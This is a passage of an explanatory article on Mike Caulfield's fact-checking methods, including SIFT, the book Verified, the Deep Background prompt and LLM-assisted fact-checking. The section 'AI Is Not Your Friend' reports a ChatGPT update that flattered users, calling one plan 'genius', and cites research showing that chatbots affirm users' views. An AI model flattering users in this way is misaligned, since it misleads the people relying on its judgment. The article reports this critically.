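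| | Seven "new elite" accounts | Six traditional news accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 3.2 million | 298.1 million |
| Views of posts on the war | 1.6 billion | 112 million |
| Average views per post | 872,000 | 376,000 |

The seven accounts had about fourteen times as many total views as the traditional outlets, but only 2.3 times as many per post. Dividing total views by average views per post suggests that the seven accounts had roughly 1,800 posts in the sample and the traditional outlets about 300. Much of the seven accounts' lead therefore came from posting more, which fits the abstract in beSpacific's *Meet 'New Elites' Who Control Twitter's Israel-Hamas News*. The difference per post is still large, even though the traditional outlets had nearly a hundred times as many followers.

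Musk may account for some of it. Since taking over X, he had replied to six of the seven accounts and recommended two of them for news of the war, although both had a history of posting misinformation. The researchers could not separate his influence from the accounts' own appeal, or measure how much X had changed since the takeover. Caulfield told Gizmodo that measuring that change would take much more work.

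Caulfield said the issue was the news environment more than misinformation. The accounts posted quickly, used emotional language and violent images, and rarely gave sources. Two that did name their sources didn't link to the articles, which makes a claim harder to trace. Mario Nawfal, who ran one of those two, called this fair criticism but said X's algorithm demoted posts with links. Stefan Tompson, of the largest account, Visegrad 24, agreed that sharing unverified news was risky but argued that if his team didn't do it, someone far worse would.

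### Verified

Caulfield wrote *Verified* with Sam Wineburg, whose studies of professional fact-checkers had influenced the four moves from the start. The University of Chicago Press published the book in November 2023. Caulfield had spent years making fact-checkers' habits quick enough for students. In *SIFT for AI*, he recalls trying each technique on hundreds of examples and removing any step he could. At first he told students to go to Wikipedia and search for a publication there, but later he had them type the publication's web address and the word "wikipedia" into Google, as in "aclu.org wikipedia".

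The book starts with people's first reaction to a post, when they feel that it proves them right or that it is rubbish before they check anything. On Guy Kawasaki's *Remarkable People* podcast, Caulfield said that the useful question is whether the thing is what they took it to be. He gave the example of an invented newspaper, the *Mississippi Ranger*. A reader trusts its story because it looks like a local paper reporting local news, but a search might show that a political consultant runs it as part of a network of imitation news sites. The reader still wouldn't know whether the story was true, but would no longer have that reason to trust it.

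This gives emotion a more positive role than the earlier advice to check it before sharing. Caulfield told the writer Audrey Watters that students who felt nothing about a claim could hardly assess it. A claim he gave them about Hunter Biden and Burisma, a company they had never heard of, was "full of nonsense words" to them. He wanted readers to notice their anger or hope, rather than become like Spock, then spend about 90 seconds finding context and see whether the feeling still seemed justified.

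Caulfield and Wineburg also distinguish cheap signals of trustworthiness from expensive ones. A .org web address suggests a charity, but anyone can buy one for about $13, and a clean design now costs next to nothing. A reputation is an expensive signal because it takes years to build. People tend to overrate the cheap signals because they can see them without leaving the page.

A careful new publication will lack hard-to-fake signals too, so the test can be unfair to newcomers. Caulfield's answer, in effect, is that readers don't have to consider every site, because the web is so large that someone who can find nothing about one source can use another. He similarly argues that Wikipedia need not cover everything or be perfect, because contested statements should have footnotes that readers can follow, and editors care about whether their changes survive.

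Caulfield also gave advice on wording searches. "Are soda taxes good?" and "Are soda taxes bad?" tend to bring up pages that match the adjective, so he suggested to KUOW that people ask "Do soda taxes work?" instead.

He was less confident that readers could always find an ideal source. He told Watters that readers want a source with expertise, strong reasons to be careful with the truth, and values like their own, but can often get only two of the three. Oil companies employ many of the engineers who best understand the safety of fracking. A Black patient deciding about a vaccine may reasonably want advice from a doctor who understands their background. Checking a source's reputation helps readers find expertise and care with the truth, but it can't ensure shared values.

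The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa endorsed the book. Watters, a good friend of Caulfield's, noted that it contained little about AI-generated material but thought its lessons still applied, because they concern people and institutions as well as technology. Another interviewer questioned why anyone needed such methods to look up how to set up YouTube TV. Caulfield agreed that the book was not really for such questions, since people can try the instructions. He meant it for claims they cannot test themselves, such as those in a chart of fentanyl deaths.

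### ChatGPT and the postscript

Caulfield and Wineburg sent the final pages to the publisher a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They begged to add something, and the publisher allowed a six-page postscript. Three years later, Caulfield called the postscript "surprisingly good" and among the most accurate predictions of where the world stood in 2025 and what skills people would need. He was judging his own forecast, and he did not list the predictions.

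In his interview with Kawasaki soon after the book came out, Caulfield said he would not yet tell people to check a claim with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. He thought LLMs were good at structure and style but unreliable on small facts. He blamed the slight randomness in how they choose words, which makes their writing varied but can also cause errors. Randomness is only part of the explanation, since a model can make mistakes with it turned off.

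He also thought LLMs suited experts better than novices, who would not know which parts of an answer to check. For claims readers couldn't test, he preferred a human author who would at least face "an embarrassing next day at work" after getting something wrong. He worried more that chatbots would draw on Wikipedia and other people's work while taking readers away from those sources. He hoped people would instead learn when to use a chatbot and when to use those sources.

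### Super Searchers and Google

Caulfield also worked with Google to develop Super Searchers, an information literacy course for people such as teachers and librarians, who can then teach others. Caulfield (2025) says in *Masterclass Workshop* that the course has been translated into more than a dozen languages. On his *About* page, he says that over 11,000 educators in India have taken the training, and he calls the course one of the most successful information literacy initiatives in history. The Indian figure shows a wide reach but not how much the teachers or their students learned, which the trials of his earlier courses tried to measure.

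The current version of the course teaches SIFT together with AI Mode, Google's search option in which an LLM searches the web and writes an answer with links. Google says the course aims to help people use these tools "thoughtfully and responsibly" and help others do the same. Caulfield had hesitated to recommend this kind of system when *Verified* came out.

Caulfield also claims that his work inspired features on every page of Google's search results. He makes this claim without naming the features. Google uses SIFT in its own course, which confirms that the company values his method, but the course description does not credit him with any part of the search engine.

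## AI-assisted fact-checking and the post at UW Bothell, 2024 to 2026

UW Bothell's staff page *IT ACT Team* (2025) lists Caulfield as Academic & Collaborative Technology Manager on a seven-person team that helps with teaching software, video production, accessibility and classroom equipment. The page, created in March 2025 and revised in March 2026, gives no start date, so he could have taken the job at any time between leaving the CIP, probably in 2024, and the 2026 revision. He writes about AI in a newsletter, *The End(s) of Argument*.

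### The change of mind

After ChatGPT came out, audiences kept asking Caulfield what "SIFT for AI" would look like. He thought the question was meaningless and answered that SIFT for AI was SIFT. He held this view until October 2024, when he gave what he considers a poor keynote at Plymouth State's information literacy conference. He had come to talk about SIFT and search, but everyone else wanted to hear about AI. He was jet-lagged and the microphone kept cutting out, but he mainly blamed his own loss of enthusiasm. He wondered if he was becoming "the Fat Elvis of SIFT", repeating his old material.

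On the flight home, Caulfield decided to give AI his full attention. He planned to give talks explaining why if it proved useless for critical thinking, and to look for other work where people needed him more if it proved excellent. He found it was somewhere in between, which left him something to contribute.

He began by getting good at using LLMs himself. He wrote prompts that broke arguments into Toulmin diagrams, which separate a claim from its evidence and from the assumption connecting the two. Over one long weekend he used an LLM to check 50 claims in the MAHA report, the Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" document, and he wrote that it worked. He didn't return to the question he had been avoiding until the summer of 2025, when three groups asked about updating old SIFT materials. He now thought people wanted to keep SIFT and have a similarly short set of tested actions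 for using AI, along with a way to teach them.

### "AI Is Not Your Friend"

In *AI Is Not Your Friend*, an essay published in The Atlantic on 9 May 2025, Caulfield objected to chatbots that behave like opinionated companions. An update to ChatGPT had made it praise nearly anything users proposed. The chatbot reportedly called one person's plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius", and OpenAI withdrew the update.

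Caulfield didn't want chatbots to offer opinions of their own at all, so fixing the flattery would not have satisfied him. In *AI Is Not Your Friend*, he proposed the rule "no answers from nowhere", under which a chatbot would pass on what people know and believe about a subject, as a map that the user can explore. He contrasted this with satellite navigation, which gets drivers to their destination without teaching them anything about the area. He admitted that the rule was less convenient and said that was the point.

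Later research casts doubt on an anonymous reader's claim, in a reply on Caulfield's blog, that chatbots only reflect the tone of what people type. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that LLMs asked for advice were 49 percent more likely than humans to affirm the user's existing view. The study behind that figure, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also found that flattering advice made people less willing to apologise and surer that they were right. The experiments concerned personal disputes, so they support Caulfield's complaint about flattery more than his remedy. People also liked the flattering answers, which suggests an obstacle to that remedy.

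### How Deep Background works

Caulfield's own attempt at a chatbot that shows its sources is Deep Background, a fact-checking prompt that he built in spring 2025 and refined over a few months. It contains about 3,500 words of instructions, which the user pastes into an LLM that can search the web. He mostly runs it on the paid version of Claude but has also used it with Gemini and ChatGPT. Caulfield, in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, and Caulfield, in *Deep Background GPT Released*, describe how a check proceeds:

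1. The user enters a claim, and the LLM works out what it asserts and what wider question it belongs to.
2. The LLM plans a search, runs it and analyses the results.
3. It gives an answer with links, and can list its sources in a table.
4. The user types a command for another round. The LLM searches again to test its first answer, then reports whether the new material changed the assessment or reinforced it.
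5. The user types "context report" for a short summary.

Caulfield uses the extra rounds because he distrusts first answers. He found that on popular scientific subjects, an LLM's first answer relies too heavily on social media, often at the expense of expert knowledge. The second round is a search for rebuttals and missing context that might correct this.

This searching is expensive, and Caulfield says the full prompt needs a paid account to run properly. He spent four hours cutting an earlier version, SIFT Toolbox, down to one that anyone could use free on ChatGPT. Other teachers have taken up the prompt. Media Education Lab's *Fact Checking with AI Superprompts* advertises a workshop in which participants enter a claim, run the prompt and interpret the responses.

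### The Nobel Prize case

In November 2025, the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact reviewed Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. PolitiFact picked out a sentence saying that physics is "traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony". The sentence had no citation and appeared to be wrong, because the prize for medicine had come first in recent years.

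Caulfield believed PolitiFact and wanted to show students the sentence as an example of an AI error, so he ran it through Deep Background to find out what kind of error it was. The answer was that Grokipedia was right, and it included a link to the programme for the 2024 ceremony, which listed physics first.

A second round turned up a possible reason for the disagreement, which was that the prizes are announced in one order and presented in another. For a third round, Caulfield entered PolitiFact's version as a rival claim. The results showed that the Karolinska Institute announces the medicine prize on a Monday, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announces physics the next day. The ceremony follows the order in Alfred Nobel's will, which starts with physics. Caulfield doubted one detail, that each institution simply announces on its own schedule, but thought the rest made sense.

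The programme gave no times, and Caulfield was about to contradict a respected fact-checker, so he used an AI feature on YouTube to find each award in a recording of the ceremony. He clicked through them in sequence and found that physics came first. PolitiFact then asked Nobel Foundation staff and updated its article after they confirmed this.

That confirmation makes this stronger evidence than most of Caulfield's examples, where he is the only judge of the result. But it is one case, and he did part of the checking himself. The free version of AI Mode mixed up the two orders, as PolitiFact had, while the paid version, at $20 a month, gave the right answer from the claim alone. Caulfield compared journalists who won't pay for an LLM to a reporter in 2005 who wouldn't pay for the internet.

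He suspected that someone at PolitiFact had read "presented" as "announced" and then looked up the announcements, though he stressed that he had no direct knowledge of this. Such a mistake is hard to correct with an ordinary search, because people look for the document that fits their reading of the claim. An LLM can bring up a reading they hadn't considered.

### Errors and "hallucinations"

People commonly call an LLM's mistakes "hallucinations", which suggests that it made something up. Caulfield uses the word only after ruling out other explanations. In his experience, most errors by LLMs that search the web come from combining search results badly or relying on weak sources. Google's AI Overview, for example, described the finale of the second season of *Lost* using scenes from the series finale. None of it was invented, and a reader who recognises that the answer mixes two finales can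 separate them. The weak sources include millions of posts and articles by Russian propagandists, which LLMs repeat on subjects with little other coverage.

He thinks the word is harmful because it gives people an excuse to stop investigating. He argued that if PolitiFact had looked for the source of Grokipedia's supposed error, it would have discovered its own mistake within minutes.

Caulfield has handled a great many AI errors, but he offers no count to support the word "most". Outright invention also remains a problem in some kinds of work. In *AI, libraries, and literacy*, the librarian Michelle Kraft (2026) lists hallucinated citations among the difficulties AI creates for researchers.

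If weak sources cause many of the errors, tampering with good sources becomes more dangerous. In *AI as "fuzzy disintermediation"*, Caulfield (2026) imagines supplement makers bribing an official to raise the recommended daily amount of fibre on the US Food and Drug Administration's page. Until recently this would have achieved little, because hardly anyone read the page, and the health sites people do read, such as the Mayo Clinic's, would not have copied an absurd figure. An LLM, however, could pass the altered figure directly to the public.

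He still considered AI an improvement for most everyday questions. He thought people mostly use it when they would otherwise not have searched at all, while critics compare it with a careful search that ends at the original source. Two years earlier, he would have guessed whether a 25-minute cooking time was for chicken thighs with or without the bone, and now he asks his phone. He predicted that people would never otherwise have searched for the answers to nine out of ten questions they put to an LLM.

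### "Get it in, track it down, follow up"

Caulfield's answer to the request for a "SIFT for AI" came out of two weeks in autumn 2025, when he put as many online claims as he could through free AI tools. He says he tested approaches on more than 1,000 items. The method has three steps:

- **Get it in.** Give the LLM the whole post, image or article, and ask nothing.
- **Track it down.** Click through to the sources behind the important facts.
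- **Follow up.** Ask for what the first answer lacked, usually the evidence for and against a specific claim.

The first step goes against most advice on writing prompts. The advice in CLEAR, a popular guide at the time, was to use simple language, put the important information first and remove irrelevant detail. Caulfield (2026) found in *New AI Information Literacy Videos Released (starring, in part, me)* that this made fact-checking results worse. Users who trim the material have already decided what matters, but the purpose of the check is to find out what they have missed. The first step also reverses his earlier advice to word questions for search engines carefully.

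His example is a viral post about the discovery of insulin. In the story, scientists walked through a ward of comatose children injecting each one, and the first woke before they reached the last bed. A reader might ask whether children really recovered that fast, but Caulfield gave AI Mode a screenshot and no question. According to the response, insulin had saved a dying 14-year-old in Toronto in January 1922, but the ward scene was a heavily dramatised retelling, and the photograph dated from around 1915 and had nothing to do with insulin. The reader's question would have missed the photograph. The second step is still needed because one of the four links supporting the response's account of the breakthrough led to Instagram.

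For the third step, Caulfield recommends what he calls a sorting prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, describes one that asked for the evidence for and against the claim that a photo showed a woman named Shirley Slade. The LLM's response began without a conclusion, went through the evidence and then concluded that the photo was a fake. Caulfield says that asking "Are you sure?" works badly, based on what he called a "very minimal test".

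Willison also noted that AI Mode usually handled the Slade photo correctly but occasionally presented the false claim as true. Individual demonstrations are therefore hard to interpret, because the same prompt might fail on the next attempt. Caulfield has broad experience from checking 1,000 items, but he ran the checks and judged the answers himself, and he reports no success rates for his method or its rivals. He does show failures in public, as in *Critical Thinking with AI Mode #44*, part of a long series of demonstration videos, where AI Mode gets part of its summary wrong while explaining a prediction about Florida's coastline.

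On 29 November 2026 Caulfield announced a new series of short YouTube videos made with Sam Wineburg. Each presents about half of them. The videos advise viewers to drop in what they are looking at, click through to the sources, and use a follow-up to focus on the evidence that matters. This is the same advice as the three-part phrase, though the videos don't teach the phrase itself.

### Students and their own thinking

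Kraft argues that students who hand too much of their thinking to AI lose the deep thinking that learning depends on. The worry applies to Caulfield's method, in which the LLM finds the evidence and often lists the objections.

He bases his reply on a class exercise called Chocolate Memory, which he ran at Simmons and Trinity in late 2025. Participants start with a news story suggesting that chocolate improves memory. They follow the links to the original paper, usually two clicks away, and find that its highlights mention flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. Each participant then writes a version of the claim and asks an LLM for a table that matches evidence to rebuttals and rates the strength of the evidence. They compare tables and argue about questions such as how much a study in mice shows about people and whether a result for supplements applies to a chocolate bar.

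Caulfield says that only someone with years of experience could list such objections unaided, so the LLM is not taking over work that beginners could have done. It gives them a rough outline of the issues, which they then check and weigh. He has a similar exercise on the 1927 film *Wings*, which contains what people often call the first gay kiss in mainstream cinema. Prompted for a historian's reading of the scene, AI Mode listed the conventions of deathbed scenes, the closeness of soldiers in the First World War and the exaggerated acting of silent film. Students can then research each idea and decide how far it changes their view.

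This is a reasonable answer for a class with a good teacher and time for discussion. It is weaker for a student working alone, who can copy the table and stop. Caulfield expects students who repeat such exercises to learn to raise the objections themselves, but his evidence so far is the enthusiasm of attendees, many of them teachers. A trial like those of his earlier courses would be a better test.

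Caulfield still believes in quick daily checks of whatever people share or react to strongly. When Stefanie Panke, who had interviewed him years earlier, asked whether his view had changed, he replied that "good habits eat deep engagement for lunch".

### Tests of LLMs as fact-checkers

One controlled test relevant to Caulfield's claims is less encouraging than his examples. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 LLMs more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The LLMs had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they lacked enough information. The researchers scored them with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, it combines how many of the claims with that rating a model finds and how often the model is right when it uses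 that rating. All six ratings count equally.

Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models built to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never supplied links. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

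DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs mainly lack the right information and can use it well once they have it. This fits Caulfield's view that errors often begin with the sources. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six supplied 98 percent of the time. A model could therefore score well by picking out the relevant summary and repeating its verdict, which is easier than weighing evidence.

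The test also differs from Caulfield's method. Each model answered a single prompt, with no second round, and lost marks for choosing "Half True" when PolitiFact had chosen "Mostly True". Deep Background is meant to supply context more than a rating. Scoring against PolitiFact would also have counted the correct answer in the Nobel case as a mistake. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about those available by late 2026. The results are a good reason to distrust a quick verdict from an LLM without search, but Caulfield doesn't recommend relying on one.

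In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, Renée DiResta (2026) describes an AI system that writes corrections for Community Notes, the programme in which X users add context to posts. A note appears only when enough raters with different perspectives agree that it is fair, and she found that this requirement limits what notes can do. She also found that many websites make access difficult for bots, which is a practical problem for any tool that has to read its sources.

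Caulfield has gone further by using an agent that checks batches of items without supervision. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, published on 23 November, Caulfield (2026) reports that he tuned the agent on a couple of hundred examples, then left it overnight with 82 new photos from X. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox version did not go on sale until June 2005. It also found an interview in which Gomez dated their first meeting to about 2009.

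Caulfield read all 82 checks and called them brilliant, but he gave no error rate and said they still needed human validation. The agent could not read SynthID, Google's hidden watermark for AI-generated images, so he added SynthID checks to a few by hand. Three years after advising people not to check claims with an LLM, he predicted that by mid-2027 every working fact-checker would be supervising a process like this one.
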